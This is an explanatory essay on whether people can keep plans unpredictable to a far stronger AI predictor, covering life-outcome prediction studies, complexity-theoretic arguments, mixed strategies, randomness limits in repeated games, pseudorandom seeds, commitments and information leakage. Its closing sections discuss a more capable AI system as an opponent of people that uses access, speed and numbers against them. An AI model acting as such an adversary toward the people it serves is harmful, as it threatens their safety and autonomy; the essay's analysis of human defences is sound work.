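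A simple model with four variables did nearly as well as the best entries. It used the mother's race, education and marital status at the child's birth, together with an earlier measure of the outcome. The teams' predictions were closer to one another than to the truth, so combining them helped little. The teams tended to miss the same families, especially those with unusual outcomes.

A high accuracy rate can mislead, as the eviction data show. According to *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*, 6 per cent of the families in the training data had been evicted. A program that always predicts "no eviction" would be right about 94 per cent of the time, slightly above the well-known limit on predicting mobility, but would identify none of the families who needed help.

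We can't tell from the scores alone whether the outcomes were unpredictable or the data were inadequate. About 2,000 training families is a small number for learning how thousands of variables interact. The surveys may also have missed something important, or the decisive event may have happened after the child turned nine. For *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024), Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 families from the study in depth. The researchers suggest that the sources of unpredictability in these families' stories may apply broadly.

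Better data can improve predictions of some outcomes. *Large language models predict cognition and education* used essays by people born in Britain in 1958 to predict their cognitive ability and education. The predictions were about as good as, or better than, those from genetic data or expert assessments. But the essays reflected abilities the writers already had. Eviction may be harder to predict because it can depend on a landlord the family hasn't met yet.

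None of these studies measured how well anyone can predict a deliberate long-range plan. A plan can be easier to predict than a life outcome if the person has good reasons to stick to it. For example, a student in the fourth year of a medical degree will probably become a doctor, though nobody can predict which patient she will see first. A plan can also be harder to predict, because each unexpected event gives the person a chance to change their mind.

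### Is human behaviour too hard to learn?

*Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) claims to prove that creating systems with human-like cognition is computationally intractable. If so, any AI systems built in the near future would be "at best decoys". If the proof applied to human behaviour, it would also limit how well an efficient learner could predict people.

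Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, sets out the theorem and explains why he thinks the claim doesn't follow. The learner sees examples from a distribution D, each consisting of a situation and a behaviour. It must find a program A, no longer than a given limit, that satisfies

Pr[ A(*s*) ∈ B*ₛ* ] ≥ |B*ₛ*| / |B| + ε(*n*).

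Here *s* is a random situation, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B*ₛ* contains those suitable in that situation. The margin ε(*n*) must be non-negligible, and the learner must succeed with non-negligible probability. Suppose two of the courier's forty doors are typical choices for her next stop. A random guess would pick one of them 5 per cent of the time, so the program only has to do noticeably better than that.

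The proof uses a problem about random inputs with yes-or-no labels, where either some short, efficient program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. Under a standard hardness assumption, no efficient algorithm can always tell which is true. But an efficient learner that worked for every distribution would let us tell, because we could train it on some of the examples and check whether its program beat chance on the others. So no efficient learner works for every distribution.

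Guerzhoy objects that D changes meaning. It is the distribution of human behaviour in the informal argument, but in the proof it can be any distribution that an efficient program can sample, including one that generates "behaviour" with a cryptographic function. The theorem therefore shows only that some functions are hard to learn, which researchers have known since Valiant's work in 1984.

He illustrates this with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The proof would work just as well if we replaced "human behaviour" with "ImageNet labels", yet neural networks have learned to classify these photographs. It would also apply to distinguishing dark pictures from bright ones, which is trivial.

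A defender could reply that people can carry out any algorithm, including a cipher, so human behaviour includes functions that are hard to learn. Guerzhoy answers that people usually need pen and paper for this. If the data include what they write down, learning may become easy. If the data leave out something essential, such as the key of a one-time pad, learning is impossible, but for an uninteresting reason.

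Guerzhoy's objection seems decisive against the proof, but he doesn't claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable. A learning algorithm needs built-in preferences that suit the patterns in its data, and nobody knows whether suitable ones exist for all human behaviour. Centaur also does noticeably better than chance in many experiments, which is all the definition requires. That can't refute a theorem about ever larger problems, but it suggests that people's choices in psychology experiments are unlike the outputs of a cipher.

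### Could anyone read a brain well enough to forecast it?

All these predictors worked from a person's past behaviour or answers. In 2008 Chun Siong Soon, John-Dylan Haynes and colleagues instead used brain scans to predict which of two buttons people would press, up to ten seconds before they were aware of deciding. The predictions were right about 60 per cent of the time. Aaronson's program did better by counting key presses, although the tasks were different.

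In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), Aaronson asks whether a much better scanner could ever learn enough about a person, without destroying her, to give the correct probabilities for her choices. It wouldn't have to foresee each choice with certainty, because Aaronson doesn't count randomness with known probabilities as freedom. For example, nobody can say when a radioactive atom will decay, but physicists know the probability exactly.

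How predictable people are depends on which features of the brain determine their choices. If large-scale features are enough, such as which neurons are connected and how strongly, a sufficiently advanced scanner could record them and a computer could run a copy of the brain. But a choice might also depend on the quantum states of individual molecules, for example in the channels that let sodium ions into a neuron. A tiny difference there could decide whether the neuron fires, and the effect could spread.

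In that case, the no-cloning theorem would prevent an exact copy. A machine that could copy any quantum bit would have to turn 0 into 00 and 1 into 11. Because quantum mechanics is linear, the same machine would turn an equal superposition of 0 and 1 into a superposition of 00 and 11. But two separate copies would be a superposition of 00, 01, 10 and 11, so no machine can copy every quantum bit.

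We could still get good probabilities from a scan if we knew how the molecules' states were distributed. Aaronson therefore speculates about "freebits", quantum states left over from the beginning of the universe to which nobody can assign probabilities. If they influence the brain, some choices might be unpredictable even statistically. He presents this as a possibility that scientists could one day refute, for instance by building a machine that predicts people well.

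There is no evidence that freebits exist or affect decisions. More plausibly, the brain amplifies small disturbances. If so, better scanning would have diminishing returns, as better cameras do at the pinball table. But many choices probably don't depend on such details. Lloyd's wife, for example, could predict his lunch order without knowing anything about the molecules in his brain.

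## Can people keep a plan unpredictable to a much better predictor?

Lloyd's wife could predict his lunch because he always ordered the same dish. If he had rolled a die under the table to choose among six dishes, she would have been right about one time in six. The same would be true of any AI system that couldn't see the die.

A predictor that can't see the roll, or anything that depends on it, has to choose its forecast independently of the roll, however intelligent it is. It therefore has a one in six chance of naming the dish the die picks. If some options are more likely than others, its chance of being right is at most the probability of the most likely option.

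### Two roads to the market

A mixed strategy is a rule that chooses among actions at random with fixed probabilities. The best mixed strategy depends on what each action is worth.

Suppose our courier can reach a street market by the harbour road, which earns her 10 euros, or by the hill road, which earns her 6. Each morning a rival firm's AI system forecasts which road she will take. If the forecast is right, the rival reaches her customers first and she earns nothing.

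If she always takes the same road, a system that models her perfectly will foresee it every time, and she will earn 0. If she takes the harbour road with probability *p*, her average earnings depend on the forecast. When the system forecasts the harbour road, she earns 6(1 − *p*). When it forecasts the hill road, she earns 10*p*. The rival will use whichever forecast leaves her with less, so she does best by making the two equal:

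10*p* = 6(1 − *p*), so *p* = 3/8.

She then earns 3.75 euros on average whatever the system forecasts.

| Her rule | Average if the system forecasts harbour | Average if it forecasts hill | Guaranteed average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always harbour | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Always hill | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a fair coin | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Harbour with probability 3/8 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 3.75 |

To follow the last rule, she can toss three coins, which have eight equally likely outcomes, and take the harbour road on three of those outcomes. She could tell everyone the rule without losing anything, as long as nobody sees the coins.

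The rule sends her down the better road less often than the worse one, because the rival has more to gain by guarding the better road. A fair coin would make her harder to forecast, since the system could be right only half the time instead of up to five times in eight. But the system would always forecast the harbour road, and she would earn only 3 euros.

A third road would raise her guaranteed average only if it were worth more than 3.75 euros. One worth 4 euros would raise it to 3.87, and one worth 10 would raise it to about 5.45.

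### What randomising costs

If nobody were trying to predict her, the courier could earn 10 euros a day by always taking the harbour road. If she tossed her coins anyway, she would take the worse road on five mornings in eight and average only 7.50 euros a day.

She also gives up the chance to outwit a weak opponent. Against a rival who always guesses the hill road, she could earn 10 euros a day by taking the harbour road, but choosing by coin toss earns her only 3.75 on average. Randomising therefore makes sense mainly for someone whose opponent predicts her better than she predicts the opponent. *The Power of Noise* gives the example of a player who begins to lose at rock, paper, scissors and can break even on average by choosing at random.

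The guarantee also holds only on average. If the system always forecasts the hill road, it will catch her on five mornings in eight. If being caught once would ruin her, she should ignore the difference in earnings and toss a fair coin, which would still leave her a 50 per cent chance of ruin.

### A few secret bits for many rounds

If the courier replaced the coins with a complicated rule, a much better predictor would probably work it out. Bill Hibbard's *Adversarial Sequence Prediction* describes the contest between predictors and evaders as an arms race in computing resources, in which a side that can simulate all its possible opponents always wins. The courier avoids this race by flipping coins that the system can't see.

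But she needs new coin tosses every day. Hubáček, Naor and Ullman (2015), in *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?*, worked out what happens to a player who runs short of them. Their simplest case is matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails. One wins a euro if the coins match, and the other wins it if they differ. The only safe strategy is to choose heads or tails at random with equal probability, which takes one random bit per round.

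Hubáček and his co-authors extend a result by Michele Budinich and Lance Fortnow. They prove that if a player's choices over *n* rounds have only *n*(1 − ε) bits of entropy, an opponent who knows her strategy and has unlimited computing power can win at least ε euros a round on average. If she has 900 bits for 1,000 rounds, the opponent can win at least 100 euros in total on average.

A slight bias in every round costs her much more than complete predictability in a few rounds. If she uses the 900 bits to toss a coin in 900 rounds and follows a fixed pattern in the other 100, she loses 100 euros. If she instead spreads the shortage evenly, so that each choice has 0.9 bits of entropy, she shows her favoured side about 68 per cent of the time. The opponent bets on that side in every round and wins about 370 euros.

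In every two-player game that requires randomness and in which one side's gain is the other's loss, the amount of randomness needed grows in proportion to the number of rounds. In the game with two roads, each choice has about 0.95 bits of entropy. A firm with a hundred couriers who each choose a road once a day, 250 days a year, would need about 239,000 random bits over ten years.

Cryptography can reduce the secret randomness the firm needs to a few hundred bits. If one-way functions exist, the firm can use a pseudorandom generator to stretch a short secret seed into all the bits it needs, and no efficient opponent can exploit the difference between those bits and truly random ones. The weaker side can then win Hibbard's arms race, because the predictor would have to try every seed to simulate every possible opponent. Hibbard cites Lloyd's estimate that the universe has performed fewer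 than 10¹²⁰ operations, and a 400-bit seed has about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰ possible values.

If one-way functions don't exist, a short seed can't keep a player's moves unpredictable. Hubáček and colleagues prove this with the method that Naor and Rothblum developed for learning to impersonate someone. The opponent plays safely and watches until it has learned enough about the seed to predict a move, then plays the best reply. The proof guarantees a gain in only one round, so the average gain per round could become very small in a long game. It was an open question when they wrote whether an efficient opponent could always win a fixed amount per round.

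A seed can also be stolen, and the thief can then predict every courier's road for the rest of the ten years. Coins don't have this weakness, because someone who sees this morning's flips learns nothing about tomorrow's.

People need far less randomness when their interests partly agree. Hubáček and colleagues describe a game in which two players earn 3 points each per round by cooperating. A player who cheats gains at most 3 extra points once, but she then loses at least 3 because the other player punishes her in every remaining round. The players can therefore cooperate openly until the last round and each toss a coin only then, so one random bit each is enough however long the game lasts.

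### Coordinating in secret

Suppose two couriers want to meet at noon each day in one of sixteen cafés without the AI system knowing which. If each rolls her own sixteen-sided die, they will meet on about one day in sixteen. If they share a secret key, each can use it with the date in a pseudorandom function and pick the café from the first four bits of the output. They will then meet every day without exchanging a message, and the system's best guess will be right only about one time in sixteen.

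A shared list of real die rolls would keep a plan unpredictable even to a system with unlimited computing power, for the same reason a one-time pad is secure, but the list would eventually run out.

They can also send each other encrypted messages, for example if one of them is ill. Encryption hides a message's content but not its length or timing. If they write to each other only when a plan changes, the system can infer from any message that the plan has changed. They can avoid this by sending one message of the same length every morning, even when there is nothing to report.

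### Sealing a plan

A commitment is a published value that hides a choice but lets the person who made it prove later that the choice was not changed. It is usually a hash of the choice, as with a sealed forecast. People use commitments to keep a plan secret when they will later have to convince others that they had it all along.

Hashing a plan is not enough to hide it. If the AI system can list 1,000 plausible plans, it can hash each one and see which result matches the hash of the real plan. A laptop that computes a million hashes a second would finish in a thousandth of a second. A choice among 1,000 equally likely plans has only about 10 bits of entropy, and hashing doesn't add any.

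The remedy is again to add a long random value to the plan before hashing it, and to keep that value secret until revealing the plan. With a 128-bit value, the system would have to test 1,000 × 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10⁴¹, combinations unless it found a shortcut. Testing that many would take all the world's Bitcoin miners about 11 trillion years.

The random value only stops the system from checking its guesses against the hash. It doesn't hide what the courier's habits already reveal.

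Commitments also let two people who don't trust each other make a random choice together. Each picks a number from 0 to 7, and they add the numbers and keep the remainder after division by 8. If either number is truly random and independent of the other, the result is truly random too, even if the other person always picks 7.

When two people flip a coin over the telephone by each choosing a number, the second to speak could choose one that gives the result he wants. So the first person sends a commitment to her number, the second says his, and the first then reveals hers. She can still cheat by hanging up when she dislikes the result, but she can't change her number. Hubáček and colleagues mention coin-flipping by telephone among the tasks that require one-way functions.

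### How plans leak

People seldom use these methods. When they try to choose randomly in their heads instead, they leave patterns that simple programs can detect. Tossing a real coin avoids this problem, but the courier will often have to take the worse road and will be tempted to ignore the result.

Suppose that whenever the coins select the hill road, she tosses them again and accepts the second result. The probability that she takes the harbour road rises from 3/8 to 39/64, or about 61 per cent. A system that has learned this habit will forecast the harbour road every day, and her average will fall from 3.75 euros to 2.34.

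A plan can also leak between the decision and the act. The courier may load the van differently for the hill road, tell a friend where she is going, or look up the traffic on her phone. If such traces let the system identify her road four times in five, whichever one she chose, her average falls to 1.50. Changing the probabilities can raise her average only to 1.76, which she achieves by taking the harbour road about 71 per cent of the time.

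She can reduce the leak by tossing the coins at the last moment, but then she has to load the van for both roads. This is practical for a choice between two roads, but much harder for a plan that takes years, such as building a factory, because almost everything done before the factory opens is preparation that others can see.

Devices also leak information, even when the encryption is sound. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern lists methods revealed in documents that Edward Snowden leaked from the US National Security Agency. The agency could intercept computers in the post and plant hardware in them, tap private cables between data centres, and use malware on USB drives to reach machines that weren't connected to any network. Gwern concludes that whether one-way functions exist is often one of the least important factors in a system's security. The examples are more than a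 decade old, but a message still has to be readable somewhere, and an attacker can read it there.

### Preparing for every option

An opponent that can prepare for every option doesn't need to know which one the courier will choose. A rival with two vans can send one down each road, and she will earn nothing even if she chooses by coin toss. In general, if she chooses at random among *n* equally good options and the rival can cover *k* of them, the rival will succeed with probability *k*/*n*.

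Adding options is therefore a good defence if they are easy to add and hard for the rival to cover. A password is an extreme case, since each additional random character multiplies the number of possibilities. But a courier has a limited number of roads, and the rival might cover them all by waiting at the market, where every road ends.

The opponent can also remove options. If the rival persuades the city to close the harbour road, even a mediocre predictor will know which road she takes. In a comment on Heninger's pinball essay, Gwern argues that control can often replace prediction. A government that can't forecast or steer hurricanes can still limit the damage by changing taxes and insurance rules decades in advance, so that fewer people build houses on the coast.

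Gwern adds that speed, accurate prediction and the power to intervene can substitute for one another. One of his examples is a robot that always wins at rock, paper, scissors. It watches the human's hand with a high-speed camera and forms the winning shape before the human finishes moving. Because the robot acts after the choice becomes visible, it needs no theory of how people choose, and it would win just as easily against someone who chose by rolling a die.

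### Winning at chess without foreseeing the moves

A strong chess player usually can't predict a weaker opponent's moves, but she wins anyway. Gwern uses 2016 ratings to show how large the stronger player's advantage can be. Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human player ever, had a peak rating of about 2882, and the program Komodo was rated 3358. The standard formula gives Komodo an expected score of 94 per cent per game. If we ignore draws, it would win a five-game match about 99.8 per cent of the time.

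Carlsen couldn't have avoided losing to Komodo by choosing his moves at random. In chess each player sees the other's move before replying, so Komodo only has to find a good move in the current position. Random moves would have made Carlsen's position worse without hiding anything Komodo needed.

In the game with two roads, hidden randomness protects the courier only because the rival has to send its van before it knows which road she will take. Whether randomness works against a stronger opponent therefore depends on whether the opponent has to commit first or can wait, watch and respond in time. In many real conflicts, the opponent does some of both. An army may have to guess where the enemy will land, but once the landing begins it can see the ships and move its reserves.

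### Does hardness protect the weaker side?

Gwern's essay mainly replies to people who think computational complexity will keep AI systems from becoming much more powerful than humans. They argue, in his reconstruction, that most important tasks are at least as hard as NP-complete problems, so a better agent can solve only slightly larger cases. On this view, solving those cases brings only slightly greater rewards, which have small consequences in the long run.

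He rejects nearly every step. Many hard problems become manageable if an approximate answer is enough, as with Helsgaun's tour of Sweden. Complexity theory also ignores constant factors, so two agents who face the same limit can differ enormously in speed. Small advantages can matter a lot in a competition. An athlete can win a race by a fraction of a second, and an investor who earns an extra 1 per cent a year can end up with a fortune. He concludes that complexity shows at most that neither humans nor AI systems are omnipotent.

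One reader objected in the discussion *Complexity No Bar to AI* that complexity is still a decent guide to which tasks are difficult, especially if we consider how hard it is on average to find an approximate answer. The objection is fair, but the argument Gwern attacks still fails, because hardness that nobody designed rarely protects the weaker side. If planning a war is hard on average, it is hard for both sides, and the side with better approximations will usually have the advantage.

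Gwern overreaches when he treats cryptography as another case of the same thing, because an encrypted message is hard to decrypt only without the key. The couriers can decrypt it in a fraction of a second because they have the key, which the AI system lacks.

The usual ways around hardness also fail against a good cipher. Approximation doesn't help, because decrypting with a key that has one wrong bit produces nonsense. Typical cases are no easier than the worst ones, since the key is random. Greater speed helps very little, because the couriers can cancel a millionfold increase in the system's speed at trying keys by adding 20 bits to theirs. A better algorithm could still defeat them, and AI systems have already found new attacks on some schemes, but finding such an attack is different from being somewhat better at everything.

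None of Gwern's arguments about complexity apply to a hidden coin toss, which no amount of computing can reveal.

His point about devices is sound, but it supports a narrower conclusion than he draws. Attackers go after phones and cables largely because they can't break the encryption. To read a message on the courier's phone, the AI system has to gain access to that phone, which takes effort and may expose the system. She can make this harder by leaving the phone at home and tossing real coins in the van. Cryptography and randomness therefore force a more intelligent opponent to rely on access, speed or numbers, though they don't make her safe.

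How much that helps depends on how much access and power the opponent has. A commenter on Heninger's essay pointed out that an average Go player could beat even an infinitely intelligent opponent if she started with enough extra stones on the board. Another replied that people who aren't worried about AI are trying to give AI systems as much of that kind of advantage as they can.
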